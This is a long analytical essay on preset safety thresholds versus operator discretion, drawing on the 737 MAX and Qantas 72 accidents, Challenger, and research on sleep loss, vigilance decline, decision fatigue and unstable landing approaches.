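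Apollo's planners had limited time and money. The program office had refused to modify the lunar module partly because of schedule and cost. The landing software for the simulators was late, and Kranz's team had only about 40 hours of training for the landing. The people who wrote the rules were not always experts. In an earlier interview, Kranz (1998) describes being sent to write mission rules for an early test launch about two weeks after joining NASA, when he "knew nothing about the space business".

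Rules also get harder to revise as they multiply. Barreiro, Chachere and colleagues report in *Constraint and Flight Rule Management for Space Mission Operations* that the controllers of the International Space Station manage about 1,000 general flight rules in a typical six-month period, plus 100 for specific flights. Approval is slow and becomes more rigid as a mission approaches. Different groups write overlapping rules and often discover late that these conflict. The documents generally leave out much of the reasoning behind a rule, so staff struggle to judge whether it still makes sense when conditions change. People may therefore leave a threshold in place even when they could revise it, as with the HIV tests whose cut-offs outlived their original purpose.

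A more serious problem arises when designers are wrong about the operator. Many safety designs depend on a person doing something within a certain time, so designers have to estimate how that person will behave. Boeing made such an estimate for the 737 MAX airliner. One 737 MAX, Lion Air flight 610, crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and another, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

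Boeing had given both aircraft an automatic system called MCAS because the new engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions. MCAS worked by a threshold. If a sensor on either side of the aircraft showed the nose too high relative to the airflow, and the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but if the high reading persisted, MCAS acted again five seconds later. On both flights, a sensor gave a falsely high reading.

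Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. It therefore classed the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". That classification determined how strict the requirements for equipment, procedures and training would be. The assumptions were consistent with guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, and Boeing used them for all its models.

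Boeing tested pilots in a simulator. Its engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would have moved it, so the pilots felt heavier controls and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. The engineers did not simulate the faulty sensor reading. In a real aircraft, that reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produced warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Without these warnings, the pilots in the simulator had one problem to recognise, while the airline crews had several.

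According to the Indonesian investigators' final report, as covered in NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training*, pilots were assumed to respond within three seconds, but the crew of the Lion Air flight that crashed and the crew who had flown the same aircraft the evening before both took about eight. ThePrint reports that Boeing allowed one second for recognising the failure and three more for reacting, and that the earlier crew needed three minutes and 40 seconds to understand what was happening and stop MCAS. They did so with two cut-out switches and landed safely. On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew fully countered all but the last few.

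The mistaken assumption was one of several causes. AVweb's *Lion Air* (2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing findings, including poor maintenance and crew errors. SINTEF (2020), a Norwegian research institute, lists a sensor that left an overhaul with an undetected 21-degree error, and the lack of any information about MCAS in the pilots' manuals or training.

Preset rules were only part of what failed in the crashes. Boeing's design also relied on the pilots to recognise a fault and override the automatic system, and two crews could not do this successfully with several alarms going off. Supporters of operator judgement can point to the earlier Lion Air crew, who worked out a solution that the automatic system did not provide, but supporters of preset rules can answer that Boeing should never have let so much depend on a quick response. Both would probably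 accept that Boeing needed a more realistic test. In Apollo's simulations, the whole team practised the whole descent with several problems at once, while Boeing tested one symptom on its own.

### Correcting an error everywhere at once

Supporters of preset rules can reply that once investigators find a design error, the manufacturer can correct it in every unit, while correcting one pilot's bad habit helps only that pilot's passengers. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing developed a software update that added layers of protection to MCAS. The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA and called for better ways of checking assumptions about how pilots respond.

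The drawback is that an error in a shared rule affects every unit that follows it until somebody corrects it. Suppose 100 identical plants each meet the same kind of danger once a year, at scattered times. If the operators decide for themselves and each has a 5% chance of getting it wrong, there will be about 5 accidents a year. If all the plants instead follow one rule that has a 5% chance of being wrong, the expected number is also 5, but the actual number will be either 100 a year or none.

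In this example, the shared rule is better only because people find and fix its errors. If investigators begin work after the first accident and replace the rule three months later, a wrong rule will cause about 26 accidents and then no more. The rule has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the average is 1.3 accidents in total, compared with 5 every year for operators who are never retrained. The example does not assume that designers make fewer mistakes than operators, though the rule's advantage would be larger if they did.

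The 737 MAX shows how much harm the delay can do. The second crash came 132 days after the first, and the aircraft was grounded three days later, on 13 March 2019 according to SINTEF. In its report that September, the NTSB warned that manufacturers and regulators were still certifying other aircraft through the process that had approved the original MCAS design.

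## How fatigue, pressure and routine change operators' decisions

Supporters of preset thresholds say that a tired or hurried operator will balance misses against false alarms worse than a rested designer. "Tired" can mean at least three things: going without sleep, spending an hour watching for something that rarely happens, even when rested, or making a long series of hard decisions with hardly a pause. Researchers study these separately because they may produce different errors, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, an operator who fails to notice a reading may need an automatic device, while one who notices it but keeps wanting more evidence before acting may only need a written limit.

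### Sleep loss

Sleep loss has a large and well-established effect on attention. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (Lim and Dinges, 2010) combined 70 articles covering 1,533 healthy adults kept awake for up to 48 hours. It reports each result as Hedges's g, the change in average performance measured in standard deviations, where a negative value means that performance got worse.

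| Measure | Effect of sleep loss (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lapses in simple attention | −0.76 | −0.95 to −0.58 |
| Reaction time in simple attention | −0.73 | −0.87 to −0.59 |
| Accuracy in working memory | −0.56 | −0.74 to −0.37 |
| Accuracy in complex attention | −0.48 | −0.64 to −0.32 |
| Accuracy in reasoning | −0.13 | −0.27 to 0.02 |

In a typical test of simple attention, people press a button whenever a signal appears, and a lapse is a response that comes very late or not at all. An effect of 0.76 means the average sleepless person does worse than about 78% of rested people. The effect on reasoning is small and may be zero, although that estimate is based on only 12 sets of results.

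Sleep loss does the most harm to watching a display and responding promptly, which a device can do all night. This is a strong argument for automatic alarms and trips, but a weaker one for no longer letting the operator weigh trade-offs, because Lim and Dinges found much less harm to reasoning. They left out decision-making because the experiments on it measured too many different things to combine.

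Their analysis also covers only people who had not slept at all, while most shift workers lose a few hours a night over many nights. *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance* compared the two and found the same pattern, with more harm to sustained attention than to working memory and other executive functions. A nap may not be enough for recovery. Schlitter, Beauchamps and colleagues (2026), in *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation*, kept 40 people awake for 40 hours, then let them spend three hours in bed. The next day they still made more errors than when rested, especially in tasks where they sometimes had to hold back a response. Their performance returned to normal only after another night with eight hours in bed.

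#### Risk preferences

Sleep loss may make operators more willing to accept risks that the designer had ruled out, but the evidence is mixed. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* (Agyapong-Opoku, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2025) reviewed 25 studies with 2,276 participants. Nine studies reported riskier choices after sleep loss, and six found no significant effect on decisions. The studies used many different tasks, and the reviewers did not pool the results, so we can infer little from these counts about the size of any effect.

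Experiments disagree about how sleep loss affects risk-taking. In *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept 37 male students awake for 36 hours and found that they took more risks in a dice game and learned less from their losses. In *Time of Day and Sleep Deprivation Effects on Risky Decision Making*, people took fewer risks in pursuit of gains after 29.5 hours awake. Neuroscience News' *Sleep Loss Impairs Decision-Making* reports a third experiment, which found no change in risk-taking among 56 adults after a night without sleep. From these results, a designer could not tell whether to raise or lower a safety threshold to correct for the effect of sleep loss on risk-taking.

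Sleep loss may alter decisions by changing how people use information, without changing their preferences. Mullette-Gillman, Kurnianingsih and Liu (2015), in *Sleep deprivation alters choice strategy without altering uncertainty or loss aversion preferences*, had 29 people choose between sure amounts and gambles, once when rested and once after a night awake. After the night awake, they showed no change in their attitudes to risk or losses. But when choosing between possible gains, they relied less on the gamble's average value, which takes some arithmetic, and more on the chance of winning, which was shown on the screen. Somebody who looks only at the chance of winning may turn down a 25% chance of $42 for a sure $3. Similarly, an operator who looks only at the probability of a rare but serious fault could make a bad decision while caring about accidents as much as ever. With so few participants,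 though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest change in preferences.

#### Adapting when conditions change

Supporters of operator judgement rely on the operator to notice that a situation has changed and respond differently. Sleep loss seems to damage this ability as well. Whitney, Hinson and colleagues (2017), in *Sleep Deprivation Diminishes Attentional Control Effectiveness and Impairs Flexible Adaptation*, tested 34 adults who had been awake for 31.5 hours and 15 who had slept. The participants watched pairs of letters and clicked the left mouse button when an X followed an A, and the right button for any other pair. After 160 trials, the researchers told them to switch to clicking left only when a Y followed a B.

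The sleepless group mostly managed the change but made many more errors. They responded correctly to the new pair 85% of the time, compared with 95% for the rested group. They also clicked left for the old pair, A then X, on 11% of the trials where it appeared, compared with about 1% for the rested group. They knew the new rule, but the old one kept interfering with their responses.

Inattention alone probably does not explain this. Whitney and colleagues divided the sleepless group by a common variant of a gene that affects dopamine receptors. People with one version of the gene adapted to the new rule almost as well as when they were rested, but their attention lapsed as much as anybody else's. This suggests that sleep loss impairs attention and adaptation separately, although splitting 34 people into three genetic groups leaves few in each. *A meta analytic investigation of the effect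 of sleep deprivation* covers 24 studies with 712 people and reports moderate harm to the ability to hold back a response.

This weakens the case for letting tired operators use their discretion, since their main advantage over a rule is the ability to respond to something new. But preset rules can also require operators to change their response. Apollo's rule on lost telemetry told the crew to abort if the loss came early in the descent but to continue if it came below low gate, and a sleep-deprived person might well still abort after continuing had become correct. Whitney and colleagues' participants were also failing to apply a written rule. For a tired operator, a simple rule that never changes, or a device that applies it, is likely to be safer than an elaborate procedure.

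### Watching for rare signals

In 1943 the British military asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job, in which people watched a hand move round a blank clock face in regular steps and reported the rare occasions when it jumped two steps at once. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how detection rates dropped steeply in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that. This decline, called the vigilance decrement, affects rested people and sets in far too quickly for a normal shift pattern to prevent it.

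Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call in the middle of the watch, or feedback on performance could reduce or even remove the decline in vigilance, according to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025). Urging people to pay attention made no difference.

Researchers have argued for more than 60 years about whether watchers lose sensitivity, meaning they get worse at telling signals from non-signals, or adopt a stricter criterion, meaning they need stronger evidence before they report a signal. A written limit on what counts as a signal can correct a criterion that has become too strict, but it cannot help somebody who can no longer tell signals from non-signals.

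Two articles from 1963 reached opposite conclusions. Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a fall in sensitivity. One difference was that Mackworth and Taylor's participants had to respond much more often. In the late 1970s Parasuraman concluded that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and the watcher had to compare each one with a standard held in memory, such as the usual loudness of a tone. The criterion became stricter in all kinds of task. In 1995 See and colleagues found that sensitivity fell in most of the 138 experimental conditions they analysed, with an average effect size of 0.71. For some years this seemed to settle the question in favour of sensitivity.

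The more recent objection is that many vigilance experiments produce almost no false alarms. As Skinner and Giesbrecht explain, a stricter criterion should reduce hits and false alarms together, but false alarms cannot fall below zero. Suppose a watcher catches 90% of signals in the first half of a session and 78% in the second, with no false alarms in either. The sensitivity formula does not work with a rate of zero, so a researcher has to substitute a small number, say 0.5%, for both halves. The calculated sensitivity (d′) then falls from about 3.9 to 3.3. But a watcher whose sensitivity never changed could produce the same figures just by becoming more reluctant to report signals.

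Thomson and colleagues asked people to watch a stream of words and report any four-legged animal. For one group, they made false alarms more common by including the names of other living creatures. When the researchers compared only the responses to real targets and these near-misses, people's criterion for reporting a target still became stricter, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell the two apart, no longer fell. Other researchers criticised the work, and Klein and Feltmate think it ignores much of the earlier evidence.

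A third possible explanation is that the watcher's attention sometimes lapses. A person who looks away or daydreams for ten seconds reports no real signals and raises no false alarms during that time. In the totals, these lapses look like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. Recent studies try to separate the three explanations by varying the strength of the signals, since a person who isn't looking will miss even an obvious one. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, the first such study found that all three contributed, but later ones using the same method found good evidence only for the stricter criterion and the lapses. Klein and Feltmate still consider it wrong to rule out a loss of sensitivity in every kind of task.

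The stricter criterion and lapses are therefore the best-supported parts of the decline. A stricter criterion leads to more misses, which are the more dangerous error, but it is not always a mistake. People often begin a watch expecting too many signals, then learn that signals are rare. In the plant example, where danger is present at 1% of decisions, an operator who wrongly expects 10% should start with a limit of −0.55. As the operator learns the true rate, the best limit rises to 0.65. An observer who recorded only the fall in detections would call this fatigue, even though the operator was getting better at the job.

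People seem to adjust their limits further than they should. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies which suggested that people watching for signals adjust until they report about as many as occur. That would be sensible if a miss and a false alarm were equally bad, but in the plant example a miss is 200 times as bad, and the best limit produces about 2,650 alarms for 100 real dangers. An operator who raised the alarm only 100 times in 10,000 decisions would need a limit of about 2.5 and would miss 68 of the 100 dangers. The average cost per decision would be about 6.8, roughly three times the lowest possible cost. A limit set in advance would prevent this criterion drift.

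Most of this evidence comes from laboratories, where volunteers watch dull displays for signals that have no real consequences. Experimenters also present signals far more often than real emergencies occur (30 an hour is common), and they sometimes add false alarms so that they can do the calculations. Klein and Feltmate acknowledge that these methods make the research less like the conditions that prompted it. After 75 years of experiments, the decline is hard to doubt, but its size in the laboratory is not a reliable guide to its size in a control room.

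### Many decisions in a row

Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions uses up mental effort, so that later decisions in a series become lazier or more cautious. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), the most famous evidence for it, examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. The judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time at the start of a session. The rate fell almost to zero by the end and returned to about 65% after the break. The researchers suggested that tired judges took the easy option of leaving things as they were.

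The study's main weakness is that it depends on cases being heard in a more or less random order. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied in the same year that the order was not random, because the boards usually tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without lawyers, who were less likely to succeed, tended to come last. Glöckner pointed out in 2016 that the timing of breaks could also produce part of the pattern. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes on average and refusals about five. If a judge with six minutes left puts off any case that looks long, the last cases before each break will mostly be refusals, even if the judge isn't tired.

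Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) say in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* that the debate over the parole study is mainly about the size of the effect, which critics argue was overestimated. An unpublished replication found a weaker effect, and later studies of judges have had mixed results. The parole study cannot show that judges' decisions would change as much if cases were heard in random order.

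#### Evidence from health care

Most later work has been in medicine. *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 publications, 72 of them quantitative. In the quantitative studies, 45% of the tests for decision fatigue gave significant evidence of it. That is far more than the one in 20 that chance alone should produce if there were no effect and every researcher had run a single planned test. But researchers defined decision fatigue inconsistently and measured it in many ways, which gave them many chances to find an effect. For example, ordering more tests late in the day and ordering fewer can both be taken as evidence of decision fatigue.

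Two studies of nurses on telephone helplines found very different results in similar settings. *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019) analysed about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on Scotland's national helpline. The odds that a nurse would send a caller to another health professional the same day rose by 5.5% with each call since the nurse's last break, and by 49% on average from just after one break to just before the next. Time since the start of the shift made no significant difference, which counts against theories that fatigue builds up over the day.

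Andersson and colleagues studied Sweden's equivalent service, where nurses use a five-level scale to rate how urgently each caller needs care. They used older data to develop their hypotheses and methods, and a journal accepted their plan before they had access to the new data, so they could not adjust the analysis to suit the results. They predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings and would more often choose the rating they usually gave for that type of complaint.

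The study's strongest comparison used overlapping shifts. In the early afternoon, nurses finishing a morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while those starting the afternoon shift had worked for little more than half an hour and taken about four. Both groups took calls from the same queue in a nearly random order, so any difference in their ratings was unlikely to come from the callers. The study also compared busy runs of calls just before and just after a break.

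Neither comparison supported the predictions. In the shift comparison, tired nurses' ratings were only 0.05 standard deviations higher, with a 95% interval from −0.002 to 0.102. Before breaks, the estimates went slightly in the opposite direction to the prediction. Andersson and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor for each of their four tests, and in all four the data were more than 22 times more likely under the hypothesis of no effect than under the alternative hypothesis.

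Those ratios make the evidence look stronger than it is, because a Bayes factor depends on what the rival hypothesis predicts. The published method assumes that effects under the rival hypothesis have a standard deviation of 10, although the urgency scale only runs from 0 to 4. Almost any real effect would look unlikely under that assumption. If the rival hypothesis instead predicts effects of around 0.2 standard deviations, the size the study was designed to detect, the urgency ratings from the shift comparison fit both hypotheses about equally well. The interval is a better guide, because it leaves room for a very small effect and makes a large one implausible. For comparison, an earlier study of an orthopaedic clinic estimated that the share of patients scheduled for surgery fell from about 40% to 20% over half a day.

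The Swedish data also contain a pattern that a researcher could easily mistake for decision fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at about eight in the morning, 19.3% at six in the evening and 21.1% at midnight. People who phone a nurse at midnight probably have more urgent problems than people who phone in the morning, which could explain the rise.

Andersson and colleagues did not measure how tired the nurses felt, and they inferred breaks from gaps between calls, some of which may have been paperwork. The nurses also used software that guided them through each patient's symptoms. This may have protected them from fatigue, in which case the result would partly support preset rules. The result doesn't show how fatigue affects people who make decisions for 14 hours or without guidance.

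Even if decision fatigue is real, it may not cause the errors that people worry about in safety work. The Scottish nurses became more cautious before a break and sent more people for care, which means more false alarms and probably fewer misses. People on a long watch, by contrast, tend to report less. Because these effects run in opposite directions, a designer could not correct for fatigue with a single adjustment.

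### Production pressure and the Challenger launch

Rested people with plenty of time can also depart from a set limit. A well-known example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, letting hot gas escape.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the history of that joint in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Its designers assumed that hot gas would not damage the O-rings, but engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They studied it, concluded that the seal still had a margin of safety, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. They repeated this reasoning when later flights came back with more damage, and each safe return seemed to confirm it. Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance"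 for the way people gradually come to treat as normal something they would have rejected at the beginning.

In Vaughan's account, managers followed NASA's review procedures closely and did not knowingly break the rules to keep to the schedule. Pressure to fly instead influenced how much evidence everyone thought it reasonable to require for stopping. An engineer who wanted to ground the shuttle had to prove that it was unsafe, and a history of successful flights made that difficult.

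In July 1985, after an O-ring in another joint of the booster had failed, NASA prohibited launches until the problem was resolved or the constraint was formally waived. According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, the manager of the booster project, Lawrence Mulloy, waived the constraint for every later flight, including Challenger's last.

On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended not launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. The forecast was much colder. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, objected that they were trying to introduce a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules. Thiokol's managers asked to confer privately and then withdrew the recommendation.

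The data to support a temperature limit were available. The engineers had concentrated on the flights with O-ring damage, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The commission later looked at all the flights together. At 66°F or above, three of 20 flights had damage, while at 63°F or below, all four did. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about one in 300. Someone could have worked this out in an afternoon months earlier, but it was much harder to do during a tense conference call, which is a good argument for setting limits in advance.

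However, unlike operators reacting in the moment, the people who normalised the damage had weeks or months between flights, access to experts, written records and formal reviews. These conditions are supposed to make design-time decisions better, but they still gradually came to accept the damage. A preset limit would have helped only if it had been harder to waive than the 1985 constraint.

Vaughan's account covers one organisation, which people investigated because it had a disaster. Engineers accept small departures from a design all the time, and most of these probably do no harm. One case can show in detail how drift happens, but not how often accepted deviations lead to accidents.

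### Learning from experience that nothing goes wrong

A series of safe outcomes can mislead people even when nobody puts pressure on them. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev demonstrated this in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004) by asking students to choose between two options with different payoffs. Half read a description of the odds. The others saw only two buttons on a screen and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid before making one choice that counted.

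In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. It was taken by 36% of the students who read the odds and 72% of those who had learned by pressing the buttons. The second group acted as if the large loss were less likely than it was.

The students typically pressed each button seven or eight times. The chance of pressing a button seven times without seeing a 10% event is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, so nearly half of them might never have seen the large loss. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that this kind of sampling error accounts for most of the difference. If they are right, the students reasoned sensibly from a sample that happened to be misleading, and telling them to think harder would not have helped.

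Suppose that each time an operator overrides a safety limit, there is a 1% chance of an accident. After 100 overrides each, about 37% of operators will have had no accident. If the risk is one in 10,000, the figure is 99%, and nearly all operators will have concluded from experience that overriding is safe. Even when operators are well rested, a designer who can pool the records of a thousand of them will see accidents that most individuals never encounter.

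Reading about risks can distort judgement too. People who learn about a rare event from a description often give it more weight than its probability deserves. In another problem, a 10% chance of winning 32 points competed with a certain 3 points, and 48% of the students who read the odds took the gamble, compared with 20% of those who learned by sampling. Engineers and regulators learn about accidents largely from reports, so they may well set limits that are too strict. (The students were playing for small sums, and real operators also have training and incident reports to draw on, so neither effect need be as large in practice.)

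### Landings that pilots should have abandoned

Airline crews almost never go around, which means climbing away and trying again, when a preset limit requires it. They must go around if the approach is not stabilised by a certain height, with the aircraft on the right path, at the right speed and ready to land. Criteria from the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent aviation safety organisation, set that height at 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud and 500 feet in clear conditions. They also limit speed to 20 knots above the reference speed for landing, and descent to 1,000 feet a minute.

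The Foundation reported in its *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017) that about 3% to 4% of approaches are unstable, and that crews go on to land in about 97% of these. It regards the failure to go around as the largest risk factor in approach and landing accidents. In an earlier analysis of 16 years of runway excursions (when an aircraft runs off the side or end of a runway), it judged that deciding to go around could have prevented 83% of them.

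On one reading, crews have gradually come to disregard the limit. They want to land, passengers and schedules give them reasons to, and almost every unstable approach they continue ends safely. Suppose 35,000 of a million approaches are unstable, crews land from about 34,000 of those, and one of these landings ends in an accident that a go-around would have prevented. A pilot who makes 400 landings a year for 30 years would then continue about 400 unstable approaches, with roughly a 1% chance of an accident from them over that career. The other 99% of pilots would retire without such an accident, and their experience would seem to them good evidence that the limit was unnecessary.

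On the other reading, the pilots know that the limit is stricter than the risk warrants. The same figures imply that full compliance would take 34,000 extra go-arounds to prevent one accident. Each would use fuel and take time, and a go-around is a demanding manoeuvre that crews rarely practise in normal service. If more than one in 34,000 go-arounds led to an accident, obeying the rule would cause more accidents than it prevented. The 83% figure does not refute this objection, because it is calculated only from flights that went wrong and leaves out the thousands of similar approaches that ended normally.

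The compliance rate alone doesn't show which of these readings is right. "Drift" implies that crews once followed the rule and gradually stopped, but a single low figure can't show a change over time. It would help to know which approaches crews continue. If they land when they are five knots too fast but go around when they are 30 knots too fast, they are applying a looser limit of their own, perhaps a sensible one, whereas if they land in both cases, they have stopped using a limit at all. Airlines record the speed, height and descent rate of their flights, so they could check which approaches crews continued and how each landing turned out.

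The Foundation's survey of pilots offers some support to both sides. Pilots who had continued an unstable approach recalled less awareness of the risks, and less discussion with the other pilot, than those who had gone around. That suggests that many of them were not weighing the evidence carefully. However, they already knew the outcome when they answered, and people who landed safely have a reason to remember the risk as small. Many pilots also considered the criteria unrealistic. The Foundation seems to have partly agreed, because it recommended revising the criteria and the heights at which they apply as well as enforcing them better.

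When crews ignore a limit 97% of the time, they are in effect deciding for themselves, although nobody chose to give them that discretion. They may also learn to treat other limits as negotiable. The airline would do better to relax the limit to one it is prepared to enforce, or to find out why crews do not follow the current one.

### Which version of the premise holds

There is good evidence that people who have lost sleep miss signals, respond late and adapt poorly when conditions change, and that even rested people report fewer rare signals after half an hour of watching. These findings favour using a device, or at least a simple rule, for detection and prompt action at night and on long, quiet watches. The evidence does not support the broader claim that operators' judgement gets worse as they make more decisions. The strongest test of that idea found little or no effect over a normal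 shift.

Operators who see hundreds of safe outcomes, and who have to deal with every interruption, have reason to accept more risk over time, and rest will not correct this. Designers can correct it with pooled data, provided they do not become used to the same deviations themselves. This change may matter more than fatigue in deciding who should set the trade-off between safety and interruptions.

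## What operators can see that designers could not foresee

Supporters of operator discretion can accept all the evidence about fatigue and drift and still argue that the person on duty sometimes knows something the rule leaves out, such as the smell of burning in the pump example. Their argument has three premises: the rule omits something relevant to the decision, the operator notices it, and the operator then responds better than they would have by following the rule.

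Discretion improves on a rule only when, in the same incident, the rule leaves out something important, the operators notice it, and they find a better response. Suppose a plant has 1,000 incidents in a decade, and in 100 of them the rule leaves out something important. If the operators notice it in 60 of those 100, and find a better response in half of the 60, discretion improves 30 incidents. Discretion is worth having only if that benefit outweighs the harm it does in the other 970. People who argue for discretion often focus on showing that rules are incomplete. That is easy to show, but it does not establish that anybody will notice the gap or know what to do about it.

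### Three kinds of missing information

Designers sometimes know that a factor matters, such as the sound of a worn bearing or the colour of a patient's skin, but have no sensor for it. Operators do not necessarily need discretion in these cases, because designers can write a rule that relies on the operator's senses, such as "stop the pump if you smell burning", and still decide in advance how to weigh misses against false alarms.

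Sometimes a condition arises that nobody foresaw. Designers cannot write an instruction or fit a sensor for it, so the case for having a capable person present is strongest here. But the operator may not have foreseen it either, and may have only seconds to recognise it.

In other cases the sensors work and the list of possibilities is complete, but the purpose of the system has changed, so the old trade-off is wrong. In the pump example, stopping is best after a rough signal, because it costs 30 units and running costs 61.5 on average. Suppose a fire breaks out next door and the pump is feeding the hoses, so stopping it would cost 150. The operator should then keep it running, although the pump and its sensor have not changed. The HIV tests that moved from screening blood to diagnosing patients had the same problem, but their manufacturers had years to revise the cut-offs.

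An operator's claim that the purpose has changed is hard to check. An operator who overrides a limit to save a day's production may give the same explanation as one who does it to fight a fire, and may sincerely believe it.

### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of a factor missing from a formula in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which compares experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anybody who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. It leaves out broken legs because they are so rare that none appeared in the data used to build it.

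A broken leg is a very favourable case for human judgement because it is easy to recognise and almost everybody agrees on what it implies. Meehl thought that few of the exceptions experts claim to see are this clear, and that people should very seldom overrule a formula.

For example, suppose the formula says 90% on 1,000 evenings, and the professor has a broken leg on two of them. A friend who overrules the formula on those two evenings corrects two errors. Suppose the friend also overrules it on 48 other evenings because it is raining or the professor looks tired, and these hunches have no predictive value. That corrects about five more errors but adds about 43 new ones. Overall, the friend makes about 36 more errors than the formula, despite being right about the leg both times. The value of overrides therefore depends on how well operators can distinguish facts like the broken leg from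 mere hunches, and this can be judged only from records of many overrides.

Designers can also write an exception into the rule for circumstances they cannot foresee. The American regulation for reprocessing plants, for example, makes an exception for shutdowns that would reduce safety. Such a clause gives the operator discretion only when following the rule would defeat its purpose.

### Possibilities that had no probability

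Anybody asked about broken legs could have given them a rough probability, but nobody can do that for a condition they haven't thought of. Bayes' rule can only redistribute belief among possibilities already on the list. In "Reverse Bayesianism" (2013), the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that when people become aware of a new possibility, they take some probability away from the old ones but keep the ratios between them the same.

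Suppose a technician thinks a vibration comes from a worn bearing (50%), a loose mounting (30%) or a bent shaft (20%), and then realises that air in the pipe could also cause it. If the technician gives air a probability of 20%, the others shrink to 40%, 24% and 16%, still in the ratio 5 to 3 to 2. This is called reverse Bayesianism because ordinary Bayesian updating rules possibilities out and scales up those that remain.

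The theory gives no rule for how much probability to assign to the new possibility. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson also object that the old ratios should sometimes change. For instance, the technician may have favoured the bearing over the shaft because of a gauge reading. Once the technician realises that the gauge could be faulty, there is less reason to favour the bearing, so the odds between these two familiar causes should change.

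Reverse Bayesianism therefore describes how a sensible person might adjust after thinking of something new, but it does not help anyone think of it. Operators have an advantage because a strange noise or an impossible reading can prompt the thought, while designers have to imagine the event without a prompt. Designers can still write rules that do not depend on knowing the cause, as Apollo's controllers did for program alarms.

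### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a system meant to prevent stalls put an Airbus A330 into a dive when it was in no danger of stalling. Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending brief, wildly wrong values to other systems. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011), the autopilot disconnected and the crew began to get warnings that the aircraft was about to stall and that it was flying too fast. The captain saw that the speed and altitude were jumping about on one display but steady on the other and on the standby instruments, and flew by the steady ones.

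The flight control computers had a rule for handling bad data on the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wings meet the air. They normally averaged the values from the first two units and compared all three. If one of the first two deviated from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds and then accepted the next values they received. This filtered out almost every spike, but if another spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers treated it as real. Two minutes after the fault began, a spike of 50.6 degrees arrived as one of these 1.2-second periods ended. It raised the average to 26 degrees, and the computers pushed the nose down.

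The captain pulled back immediately, but the controls did not respond for about two seconds. The aircraft lost 690 feet before the captain could bring it back up. The dive threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seatbelt to the ceiling and injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. A second, gentler dive followed less than three minutes later. The captain then flew by hand to Learmonth, in Western Australia, and landed.

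The rule did not handle spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The crew knew that one source of data was unreliable, but none of the many messages on their screens indicated that it might affect the flight controls. The captain's response was better than the computers', but it came after the dive had begun and at first had no effect. Designers disagree about how easily a pilot should be able to overrule such protection. On this flight, instant control would probably not have prevented most of the injuries, because the captain could react only after the dive had begun.

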